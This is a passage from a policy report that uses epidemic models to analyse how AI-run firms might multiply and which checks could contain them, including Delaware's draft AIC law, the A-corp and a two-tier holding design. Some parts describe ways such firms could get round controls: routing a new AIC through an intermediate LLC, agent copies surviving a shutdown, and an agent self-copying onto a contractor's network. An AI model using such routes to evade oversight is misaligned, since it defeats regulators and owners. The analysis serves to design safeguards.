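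### Retries and shared refusals

The bank pass rate of 0.15 assumes that a firm applies to one bank and gives up if it refuses. If the firm can apply to others and each decides independently, the chance that at least one accepts rises quickly:

| Banks tried | Chance that at least one accepts | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 2.24 |

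If each bank has a 0.85 chance of refusing a firm, the chance that all four refuse is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 0.48. Trying two banks leaves R just below 1, and trying six fully offsets the banks' new strictness.

A rule that limited each new company to two applications a year would need a shared record, because a bank cannot see applications to its competitors. The record could also hold refusals. If every bank followed the first bank's refusal, four tries would give a company no better chance than one, and R would stay at 0.54. Partial sharing could also keep R below 1. If each refusal had a 50% chance of reaching all the other banks, four tries would give a pass rate of about 0.25 and R would be 0.91.

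Payment processors already share a list of merchants they have dropped, and the IRS keeps a smaller list of Social Security numbers that can't be used to obtain more company tax numbers. The IRS updates its list weekly, and it added nine Social Security numbers after auditors found that people had used them to obtain thousands of company tax numbers, according to *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

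Sharing refusals between banks also spreads mistakes. If each bank wrongly refuses 5 per cent of honest founders, and 10,000 honest founders each try two banks, both banks refuse 25 of them when they decide independently and 500 when the second copies the first. Founders would therefore need a way to appeal against a shared list, and the list would do less harm if it recorded confirmed fraud or a breached limit rather than one bank's doubts.

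### One lax route beside a strict one

A strict bank has little effect if a firm it refuses can go to a lax one. If one bank accepts 15 per cent of applicants and another accepts 60 per cent, a firm that can apply to both has a 1 − 0.85 × 0.4, or 0.66, chance of getting an account. R would then be 2.38, higher than the 2.16 at the start of the example, because the firm has two chances. If only some firms could reach the lax bank, R would exceed 1 once their share passed a quarter. The same calculation applies to registries that compete for business.

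Some firms might avoid banks altogether and trade in stablecoins. They would form a second population, linked to the first because firms of either kind could found firms of the other. Kuniya describes a similar situation for diseases that spread in two groups. If the second group can sustain the infection by itself, measures that affect only the first group cannot stop it. Likewise, strict banks could not shrink a population of stablecoin firms that each founded, on average, 1.1 others of the same kind.

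Two populations can also keep each other going when neither could survive alone. Suppose that each firm with a bank account founds 0.54 others with accounts and 0.5 stablecoin firms, while each stablecoin firm founds 0.6 of its own kind and 0.4 with accounts:

1. One firm with an account founds 0.54 more directly.
2. It also founds 0.5 stablecoin firms, and each of those leaves a line of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 firms, counting itself.
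3. Those 1.25 stablecoin firms found 0.4 firms with accounts each, which adds 0.5.
4. In total, one firm with an account leads to 1.04 others, so both populations grow slowly.

Cattle and badgers in Britain may maintain bovine tuberculosis in this way. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* argues from published estimates that neither species could sustain the disease alone, if the estimates for both hold in the same area. In the example with firms, slightly stricter checks by banks could bring the total below 1, and so could identity checks at exchanges. Regulators who looked at only one population would see an R of 0.54 or 0.6 and might conclude that they didn't need to act.

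### Limits per person

Unlike a refusal, a cap on how many firms one person may answer for sets a maximum number of AI-run firms, whatever R is. If 200 people are willing to act as registrants and each may serve five such firms at a time, no more than 1,000 can exist at once. A population that started with ten firms and an R of 2.16 would reach the cap in its sixth generation. After that, a new firm could start only when an old one closed, so each firm would on average be replaced by one other.

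Diseases face a similar limit. In one of Kuniya's models, people are born susceptible and become immune after infection, and the disease settles at a level where each case infects one other person on average. Willing registrants are like the susceptible people, except that good enough pay can attract more of them. A nominee who wanted $60,000 a year from only five companies would have to charge each $12,000 a year, which many small firms could not afford.

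#### When a few firms do most of the founding

An average such as R can hide large differences between individuals. Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023), in *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, report that 10 to 20 per cent of people infected with the virus that causes COVID-19 accounted for 80 per cent of new infections, while most infected people passed it to few others or none. In their simulations, limits on gatherings controlled such a disease far better than one that spread evenly with the same R, and the authorities did not need to know in advance who the superspreaders were.

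The same may be true of firms. If 90 of every 100 AI-run firms founded no others and the remaining ten founded 216 between them, R would be 2.16. Limiting each parent to five new firms would cut the total to at most 50 and R to at most 0.5. If instead 84 firms founded two each and 16 founded three, R would also be 2.16, but the limit would have no effect. The limit would have to apply to all of an owner's firms combined, or a parent that had reached it could have one of its offspring found the next firm.

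#### Caps that already exist

Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014) bars anyone from being a director of more than 25 private companies at a time. Exceptions include some companies that hold Central Bank licences (Oireachtas, 2024). With 200 registrants, a cap of 25 would allow 5,000 firms.

Enforcement of the 25-directorship limit has been weak. Business Post's *Over 150 people hold directorships at 25 companies raising governance concerns* reports that 151 people held more than 25 directorships, and that the government lacked the data to track breaches properly. Some of the 151 may have been covered by exceptions to the limit.

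The Irish cap also counts only current posts. The Irish Times' *Ireland's top 10 directors* describes two people at a company-formation business who were on record as directors of 409 and 399 live companies. The business said its employees served for one day to speed up incorporation, then resigned in favour of new directors. Such a cap can limit how many firms exist at once, because the new directors have caps of their own, but it doesn't stop one person from helping to found hundreds of them.

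The American limit of one EIN a day for each responsible party has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't cap the total. TIGTA found that nine Social Security numbers accounted for 10,271 EINs between January 2018 and December 2023, an average of about 1,140 each, or about one every two days. A limit of five live companies per person would have prevented this, but the daily limit would not have, even if the IRS had enforced it perfectly.

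The IRS did not always enforce the daily limit either. TIGTA counted 8,206 EINs that went to the same responsible party on the same day over three years. The IRS expects to fix this in January 2027. It also told TIGTA that it would raise the limit to ten a day from October 2025, because some businesses need an entity in every state where they operate. However, IRS's *Employer identification number* still gives the limit as one.

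Journal of Accountancy (2019) reported a change that bars companies from using their own EINs to obtain more. Yet TIGTA found that more than 126,000 EINs issued from June 2019 to December 2023 had another entity as the responsible party, mostly because of errors in manual processing. These were well under 1 per cent of the total, but a cap on the number of firms per person would not cover firms with no person attached.

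To enforce a cap, the office also has to know who is applying. The IRS rated its online application at the lowest of three levels of identity assurance, which does not require linking the applicant to a real person. TIGTA recommended the next level up, and the IRS agreed to adopt it if its yearly reviews supported the change. Britain's personal codes for directors would make a cap easier to enforce there.

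### Firms that humans keep founding

When R is below 1, the size of the population depends on how many AI-run firms humans keep founding. If humans found *m* firms in each generation, that generation consists of those firms plus the offspring of the previous one, and the population levels off at *m*/(1 − R).

If humans found 100 firms in each generation and R is 0.5, the population settles at 100/(1 − 0.5), or 200. Starting from nothing, it would reach 100, 150, 175 and then about 188. Each human-founded firm leads on average to two firms, counting itself.

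Measles in the United States behaved like this after the country eliminated continuous transmission. Travellers kept bringing the virus in, and local outbreaks kept dying out. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* (Blumberg, Worden and colleagues, 2015) puts R at 0.52 for 2001 to 2011 and assumes 60 introductions a year in one calculation. Those figures imply about 125 cases a year without the disease sustaining itself.

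The formula shows which measure is worth taking at which point:

| New firms from humans per generation | R | Population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 133 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 |

When R is near 1, a small reduction in R shrinks the population greatly. Once R is down to 0.5, stricter checks on firms started by other firms shrink the population less than would halving *m*, the number of firms that humans start. Conversions of existing businesses, like the one Skyfall AI plans, also count toward *m*.

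A sudden jump in numbers does not prove that R has risen above 1. In the California measles outbreak of 2014 and 2015, 40 people caught the disease at a theme park and 91 more cases followed. Blumberg and colleagues estimated R at 0.69, which suggests that the outbreak was large mainly because so many people were infected at the start. Their uncertainty range extended slightly above 1, so they could not rule out that measles had begun to sustain itself. If one investor opened 40 AI-run shops in a month, the register would show a similar jump, and regulators would need to know who founded later shops to tell whether R was above 1.

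That information would also let them estimate R. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* subtracts the share of imported cases from 1. Of the Iranian cases from 2014 to 2016, 21 per cent were imported, so R was about 0.79. For firms, R would be 1 minus the share that humans founded on their own initiative, provided that the population is roughly stable. A registry could not estimate this from its present records because a human signs for almost every company, which would make R appear to be about 0. The application form would have to ask whether another business had supplied the money, software or instructions.

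### Closing firms sooner

Checks that continue after a firm opens can close it sooner, which gives it less time to try to found others. Isolating patients early limits infections in the same way. Kuniya shows that if isolation removes infectious people from circulation twice as fast, R halves. With R at 2.16, gatekeepers would have to make AI-run firms close a little more than twice as fast as they otherwise would for their population to shrink.

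Suppose the firm in the example lives for five years and attempts two foundings a year. If banks closed such firms after an average of three years, each would make six attempts and R would be about 1.3. Barring firms from founding others in their first two years would also leave six attempts and the same R. Together, the two measures would leave one year for founding, or two attempts, and R would drop to 0.43.

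However, banks have little reason to close a lawful firm's account, and may not know that AI runs it. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem with COVID-19. Infected people without symptoms often can't be told apart from healthy people, so measures have to cover everyone. The paper adds that the response must be fast when cases multiply fast.

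Tracing can help even when it misses many cases. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated bird flu spreading between people, with each case infecting an average of 1.1 others. Although 40 per cent of infections had no symptoms and investigators traced only 40 per cent of contacts, tracing and isolation cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than ten. Similarly, a bank or regulator that closed a fraudulent firm could look at the firms that the fraudulent firm had paid to set up.

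### Selection for firms that pass

R will not be the same for every firm, and checks change which kinds remain. Start with 100 firms whose R is 0.8 under a new rule and one firm whose R is 1.2, perhaps because its paperwork is better. If each firm's offspring inherit its R, the average numbers develop like this:

| Generation | Firms with R = 0.8 | Firms with R = 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
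| 4 | 41.0 | 2.1 | 43.0 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| 11 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| 26 | 0.3 | 114.5 | 114.8 |

The total number of firms falls by 84 per cent by generation 12, so anyone who looked only at the total might conclude that the rule had worked. In that generation, the firms that the rule does not stop begin to outnumber the other kind. By generation 26 there are more firms than at the start, and nearly all of them are the kind that the rule does not stop.

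These are averages, and the line of a single firm with an R of 1.2 has an 83 per cent chance of dying out. If ten such firms appeared, the chance that all ten lines would die out is only 16 per cent. Each firm that a human founds could be of a successful kind, which is another reason to care about *m* when R is below 1.

Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated this process for animal viruses that repeatedly infect people. In one run, 6,173 introductions took place before a well-adapted virus established itself, and only 0.16 per cent of the outbreaks had exceeded two cases, so there was almost no warning. When the virus adapted in small steps, larger outbreaks that died out tended to appear first. A registry that recorded parentage could likewise watch for unusually large families of firms, but finding none would be only weak evidence that AI-run firms were not about to spread.

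Which kinds of firms survive depends on what gatekeepers test. If banks look only at the quality of the documents, firms with good documents will multiply. If they test whether a company pays its wages and taxes and delivers what it sells, firms that do so will multiply, which would be a good result even if it left more AI-run firms. Even if firms cannot change a requirement, just as a virus cannot change the target of a host-targeted antiviral, the requirement can still favour some firms over others.

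Limits on numbers also favor some firms over others. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* finds that lockdown-like restrictions reduce the survival chances of variants that rely on superspreading much more than those of variants that spread evenly. A cap of five foundings would similarly eliminate firms that found 20 at once and leave those that found one or two each. The cap would probably have less effect over time than it seemed to have in its first year.

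### Gates that are not independent

The multiplication behind R = 2.16 is correct only if passing one gate doesn't change the chance of passing the next. But banks rely on evidence from the registry and the IRS, often including the letter that confirms a company's tax number (Taxpayer Advocate Service, *When Taxpayers Struggle to Obtain an EIN, Everyone Loses*, 2025).

If all four gatekeepers in effect judged the same things, any application that passed the strictest would pass the others too. The chance of passing all four would then be the lowest of their four acceptance rates, 0.5, and R would be 5. Cutting the bank rate to 0.15 would lower R only to 1.5, not 0.54, and the population would still grow. It would shrink only if the strictest gatekeeper accepted fewer than 10 per cent of applications.

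At the other extreme, the refusals might overlap as little as possible. Of every 100 applications, the registry refuses 10, 50 lack a registrant, the bank refuses 40 and the payment provider refuses 20. These add up to 120, so together they would stop every founding. The same four pass rates could therefore give any R from 0 to 5.

Overlap between different kinds of gatekeeper helps firms, because a bank that only confirms what the registry has checked stops no additional firms. But when a firm tries several banks in turn, overlap between them hinders it, because the second bank refuses the same applicants as the first. A new check reduces R most if it examines something that earlier checks did not, such as how many other firms have the same owner or where the money goes after the account opens.

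Pass rates may also change as firms become more numerous. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models populations of misaligned AI agents that add new members. If members work alone, the population grows only if their success rate exceeds the loss rate divided by the number of members each success adds. If they cooperate, success becomes more likely as numbers rise, so a small population can shrink while a larger one with equally capable members grows. The model is theoretical, but AI-run firms could also cooperate lawfully by lending to one another or sharing bookkeeping and legal services. An R measured among 50 firms might then be too low for 5,000. More firms would also attract more attention from regulators, which could lower R.

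### Growth without founding

R counts firms and does not measure their activity. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controlling agent and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system. Similarly, a company with fifty shops counts as one firm.

Suppose R is 0.8 and the average firm doubles its number of shops in each generation by opening branches. After five generations, 100 single-shop firms would have fallen to 33, but they would average 32 shops each, about 1,050 in all. Stricter checks on new companies could speed up the growth in shops by steering firms towards branches.

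Whether that would count as a failure depends on the purpose of the checks. For workers or competitors, 1,050 AI-run shops have much the same effect whether they belong to 33 companies or 1,050. For a court or a regulator, 33 companies are easier to deal with, because each has an owner to question and a main bank account to freeze, and one order can close all of its shops.

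## Company forms designed for AI managers

Regulators can't count or close AI-run firms without knowing which companies AI agents run, and registries don't record that. A draft bill in Delaware would give such firms their own legal form. Two law professors and a philosopher have proposed another, and a third could be modelled on ordinary company groups. All three designs include rules about who may found an AI-run firm, so they would also govern how these firms reproduce, whether or not their designers intended this.

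### Delaware's draft bill

A resolution gave the Delaware AI Commission until January 2026 to draft legislation for testing AI agents in business, according to the state's press service, Delaware News. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that a committee produced its proposal in June 2026.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would set up a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary programme in which officials supervise tests and can exempt participants from some state rules. It would also create a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. The manager of an ordinary LLC has to be a person or another company. An AIC could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and enter any lawful business except banking.

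Several provisions would affect how AICs reproduce:

| Provision | Effect on reproduction | Part of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A state committee approves each applicant, and each test needs its own application | Officials can refuse any new AIC | Sandbox |
| A test lasts at most 24 months | An AIC has little time to found others | Sandbox |
| An AIC has one member, either an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC | Every AIC has a single owner to question | Company law |
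| An AIC may not be the member of an AIC | An AIC can't directly own its offspring if they are AICs too | Company law |
| The member must supply a minimum amount of capital | Each founding ties up cash | Company law |
| The public certificate names the member and states that an AI agent manages the company | Anyone can count AICs | Company law |
| The registered agent must also serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs | A family of AICs can't easily supply its own agent | Company law |
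| An AIC without a member must dissolve | No AIC can outlive its last owner for long | Company law |

The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, and six would have to agree. They would normally have 30 days to decide. An applicant would have to describe the risks, plan how to wind the test down and swear that it could switch the agent off. The committee could attach conditions, and nobody could appeal a refusal to a court.

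This is close to the old system in which a legislature granted each company its charter, but the arrangement might not last. Spotlight Delaware reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a June meeting that the state wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into its permanent laws if the tests go well. If legislators carried over only the company-law part, the committee and the time limit would disappear. The registry would then have to accept any AIC certificate that met the legal requirements, as it does for LLCs.

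#### Owners, capital and agents

The company-law part lets an individual own an AIC, but only an entity can apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person would therefore have to form an ordinary company and apply through it.

Ownership would be easier to trace than in an LLC. A member can sell its stake only as a whole, only to someone who qualifies as a member, and only by amending the public certificate. Any other transfer is void. A member that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt loses its membership, and an AIC with no member must wind up. The draft thus rules out the memberless company that Bayern tried to build from an LLC.

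The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital, and the draft gives no figure. An AIC would need at least that much in cash, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than the same amount. The member would have to add money whenever the AIC fell short, and a creditor could enforce that duty.

The registered agent needs an office in Delaware where a human officer, director or managing agent is generally present during business hours. This requirement and the ban on banking keep AICs from easily taking over two of the services that new firms depend on.

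In the sandbox, an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. Read literally, this would let an AIC supply wholesalers but not sell to individual shoppers, so Andon Market would not fit. The drafters may not have intended this, because they also require AICs to tell counterparties where to report consumer complaints.

### Whether an AIC could found another AIC

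According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's rules contain various "human touches". She then asked whether the state should let an agent start one.

The draft bars an AIC from being another AIC's member, but it does not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC, and an LLC can be the member of an AIC. Suppose Ana owns Top LLC, which is the member of Candle AIC. Candle forms Middle LLC for $110, and Middle applies to be the member of Book AIC. Candle is not Book's member, so the bar does not apply. Book's certificate would name Middle, but Middle's certificate would not have to name Candle, so a reader of the public register could not tell that one AIC had founded another.

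Other provisions could still stop Candle, with varying certainty:

- The committee could refuse Middle's application, or approve Candle in the first place only on condition that it formed no companies. The draft tells the committee to judge whether an applicant understands its test and can protect counterparties. It does not tell the committee to consider how many firms might follow, or require the application form to ask who owns the applicant, though the committee could add that question.
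- Candle may act only within the purpose stated in its certificate. If the purpose were selling candles, founding a bookshop would fall outside it. The Secretary of State could then order Candle to dissolve, and Top would lose its protection from Candle's debts if it knew, or should have known, what Candle was doing. A purpose that included investing in new companies would avoid this problem.
- The application requires proof that both the applicant and the new AIC have enough capital. If the minimum were $50,000, Middle and Book would each need that much, and Candle would have to keep the same amount for itself, or $150,000 in all. The $60,000 that Andon Market had left in September would cover one company.
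- The applicant must name an individual as its contact, and each AIC must give its registered agent the details of an individual who represents the member. An AI agent could not complete the founding without finding a willing human, but that person would not owe the AIC's debts just by taking the role.
- The sandbox would close after 30 months. If Candle opened in the second month and each AIC took a year to found the next, Book would open in month 14 and a third AIC in month 26, four months before the end.

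If the AIC moved into permanent law without the sandbox, only the requirements on purpose, capital and a human contact would remain. The simplest fix would be to bar any member that an AIC owns or controls, directly or indirectly, and to require applicants to disclose their owners.

Even that would leave an easier route open. Candle could own an ordinary LLC and let a copy of its agent run the business, with a human or a company as the formal manager. The AIC rules limit only the reproduction of AICs, so this AI-run firm would never go before the committee, and creating it would cost only the $110 filing fee.

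### What officials and the public would learn

An AIC's name would have to include "AIC" or "Artificial Intelligence Company". Before dealing with anyone, it would have to give its member's name and registration number, the date the test ends and the address for complaints, and state that Delaware doesn't endorse it. Its certificate of formation, which banks often ask for anyway, would state that an AI agent conducts the business.

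The draft would also give officials evidence that registries and banks lack. The member must keep records for two years after the test, and the draft defines these to include everything the AI agent receives or produces. The Secretary of State could ask to inspect them and might see that Candle's agent had copied its instructions to a second agent, even if no money had passed between the two firms.

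The public would see much less, because the draft exempts participants' applications and other submitted records from Delaware's public-records law. Quinn identifies this exemption as the main question about transparency. Officials could share the records with other regulators and grand juries. The certificate would name the member, but if the member were an LLC, the public might not learn who owned it.

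The committee must publish a final report, but the Act may expire before the report is due. The programme could start as late as six months after enactment and run for 30 months, ending 36 months after enactment, on the day the whole Act expires. The report would be due up to six months later. Unless legislators extended the Act or the committee reported early, nobody would clearly have a duty to publish it.

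A public label could also discourage owners from using the form. If banks and landlords treated AICs as riskier, an owner could form an ordinary LLC and let an AI agent run it without disclosing this. Counts of AICs would then undercount AI-run firms.

### The argument for admitting AI-run companies

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a ban on AI-run companies would probably fail. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs. He and Patibanda-Sanchez expect autonomous businesses to appear wherever the law is most favorable to them. They argue that if the United States offers no careful legal home for these businesses, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Under their plan, there would be an identifiable party to sue, officials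 could watch the tests, and each company would have capital set aside for claims. They add that the modern corporation and the series LLC also met resistance at first and later became common.

Competition between jurisdictions makes the prediction plausible, and Delaware already has a rival in Argentina. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a company that needs no human owner or director.

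The argument is weaker as a case for this particular bill. AI-run firms don't have to go offshore today, since any Delaware LLC can follow an AI agent's advice. The state could require those firms to disclose their AI management without offering them a new form. A business that wanted to avoid the courts would have little reason to apply to a programme that let officials read its records and shut it down. The sandbox would mostly attract firms that didn't mind supervision, so regulators might learn a lot about careful operators but very little about the others.

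Its sponsors also have something to gain. Taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez called a new company form a "huge benefit" to the state. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, more than twice as much as an LLC. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, run the sandbox, set the minimum capital and oversee the registry that collects the fees.

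### Objections and the inquiry in Congress

Critics have focused on liability. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the protection for owners too generous and poorly justified. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection works like that of any limited liability company.

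Both have a point, because the draft is stricter than LLC law in one respect and looser in another. The duty to keep adding capital could cost a member more than its original investment, which is unusual for a company with limited liability. But people harmed by a properly funded AIC could not make the member pay merely by showing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. They would have to prove something more, such as fraud, a wilful breach of the law or knowledge that the AIC had strayed from its purpose.

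The duty to add capital is also worth only as much as the member can pay. Suppose Top LLC has $110,000, puts $50,000 into Candle AIC and keeps the rest, and Candle's agent then causes $300,000 of damage. A creditor could claim Candle's $50,000 and enforce Top's duty to add money, for at most another $60,000. Ana, who owns Top, would normally owe nothing, and $190,000 would go unpaid. Requiring applicants to be entities puts this second layer of protection from liability between every AIC and the humans who profit from it. Whether the protection is too generous depends largely on the minimum capital, which nobody has set.

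The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, points out that an owner keeps the liability protection by funding the company, logging the agent's activity and making the disclosures, but that these steps don't settle whether a court should hold the company to a particular contract the agent signed. The draft partly addresses this by making the manager an agent of the AIC and presuming that the manager intended whatever it did. But it also limits the AIC's powers to its stated purpose and presumes that outsiders have read the certificate. If Candle's agent signed a contract to buy farmland, the seller might therefore have trouble enforcing it.

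On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the AIC, including details of safety assessments and industry's role in the plan. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. His committee's press release said he was investigating the potential for harm and the lack of transparency. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

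Comer's letter does not change the law, and the bill was still a draft on 19 November. Legislators expect to take the bill up in 2027. It needs a three-fifths vote in each house, because Delaware's constitution requires that majority for a new tax or licence fee.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with a different worry, that people applying the law often won't be able to tell which AI did something. In its opening story, a person lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

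The article separates two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects an AI's action to the human behind it, much as KYC rules connect a payment to a person. Thick identity divides AIs into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, for the same reason that it can punish both an employee who commits a crime and the employer who should have prevented it. Even a careful owner can't watch every decision an agent makes, and penalising the owner would do little to change the agent's behaviour.

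The algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", is a proposed company that humans would own and AIs would run. Founders would have to register its owners publicly, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Each A-corp would have a unique number and a digital certificate, a secret key that proves an instruction comes from that company.

#### Checking credentials

The certificate would work in four steps:

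1. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. One might let an AI read network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100.
3. An AI that wants to buy something presents its token to the seller.
4. The seller checks that the token is genuine and covers the purchase.

Businesses already control staff access to their software in much this way. Sellers would have a strong reason to check for a valid certificate, because without one the A-corp has not legally acted. A wholesaler who shipped $5,000 of candles to an AI without checking might find that no company owed the money. If the certificate is valid, the act is legally the A-corp's, even if a subagent disobeyed instructions. This rule settles the question about contracts that Delaware's draft leaves partly open.

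The signatures could also let investigators trace a purchase from the token to the manager, and from the company to its owner, without deciding whether seventeen copies of an AI count as one agent or seventeen.

#### How thick identity would emerge

Thick identity would not require anyone to work out an AI's goals. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and it would hold both through its A-corp. A manager that gave full permissions to an AI with different goals could lose both, so it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, which a fine or a damages award could influence.

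Their selection process depends on which companies survive and leaves out reproduction. If A-corps could also found other A-corps, the most common kind might not be the one that guarded its resources most carefully. Penalties would also be less effective, because a court that bankrupted one of 40 copies would leave 39 pursuing the same goal.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would create an A-corp for every copy of themselves, because registration and capital cost money and because splitting a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. The difficulty of running a split business is a good reason not to divide one business too finely, but it has little bearing on a shop that founds a second, independent shop. Registration and capital costs may not deter much either, since Crawford already advises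 giving each money-making agent its own LLC. The A-corp design would limit reproduction only if legislators set the fees or the minimum capital high enough.

The requirement for identifiable human owners could do more to limit the reproduction of AI-run firms. If it meant that humans must hold the shares directly, an A-corp could not own another, and a named person would have to accept ownership of each new one. A passive owner might accept forty, but a public register would list all forty under that person's name.

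Unlike Delaware's drafters, Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they suggest the law may eventually have to require an A-corp for every capable agent a person deploys. To reach companies that register in lenient places, they would make compliance a condition of things most firms need, such as access to American customers and to computing power. Cloud providers would then become gatekeepers, with a legal duty to check compliance.

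### Two tiers of company

In a simpler design, modelled on company groups, each AI-run company would belong to a holding company with human directors. The AI-run company could trade, hire staff and own property, but it could not own or form another company. Only the holding company's directors could approve a new company.

Existing arrangements come close to a two-tier law. Crawford advises having a parent company own each agent's LLC, and applicants to Delaware's sandbox would also be parent companies. But neither arrangement requires humans to control the parent, so an AIC could own Middle LLC and use it to reach a second AIC. A two-tier law would prevent this because an AI-run company would own Middle.

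The holding company would also make it easier for regulators to act. If a person had forty AI-run shops under one holding company, one order to its directors could close all of them, and its bank could see money going to each new shop. The law could also make the holding company liable for part of its subsidiaries' debts. If each shop had a 5 per cent chance each year of failing with $50,000 unpaid, the holding company would expect two failures a year, with $100,000 of unpaid debts, and would owe part of that sum. Its directors would then have a reason to be careful about opening more shops.

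The design depends on what counts as human control. Human directors could give the agent advance permission to found any number of companies, or approve every request without reading it. A law could require a separate decision for each new company and make the directors personally answerable for it. A person could also set up several holding companies, so a cap would have to apply to the person.

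The two-tier rule would not cover an AI-run shop that sent its instructions to a stranger whose own holding company then paid for a second shop. Delaware's record-keeping duty could reveal that the second shop came from the first, and a two-tier law might adopt the same duty.

### The three designs compared

| | Delaware's AIC | A-corp | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may found one | In the sandbox, a Delaware entity that the committee approves | People willing to appear as its owners | A holding company whose human directors approve it |
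| What is public | The member's name, the purpose and the fact that an AI agent manages it | The human owners, and a credential that others can check | The link to the holding company and its directors, if the register records both |
| Who can end it | The member, the Secretary of State or a court | A court that takes its property, and presumably its owners | The directors or a court |

Delaware's sandbox would give the state the most control over founding, because its committee could refuse an application that met every written requirement. The A-corp would best show who was behind a firm, since the AIC's certificate can name only another company. The two-tier design would make it easiest to close a group of related firms at once. A legislature could combine these rules by requiring publicly identified human owners, a holding company and a statement that AI runs the business.

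Closing a company does not delete its AI agent. In Delaware, the applicant would have to swear that it could switch off its own agent, but copies the agent had made for other companies would keep running.

For all three designs, it is also hard to define which firms must use them. Kevin Werbach writes in the abstract of *Agents, Inc* that the law can't work on AI agents without ways to identify who is responsible, establish who had authority and make sure there is money for claims. The designs provide some of these, but only for firms that use them. Delaware's draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". Humans still step in on some decisions at Andon Market, so its owners could argue in good faith either that the definition covers Luna or that it doesn't.

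A legislature could rely on creditors instead of inspectors to identify undeclared AI-run firms. If owners lost limited liability whenever a court found that they had let AI run an undeclared firm, anyone with an unpaid claim would have a reason to look for evidence. Owners who were unsure whether their firm counted as AI-run would probably declare it, because declaring would cost them far less than paying the firm's debts.
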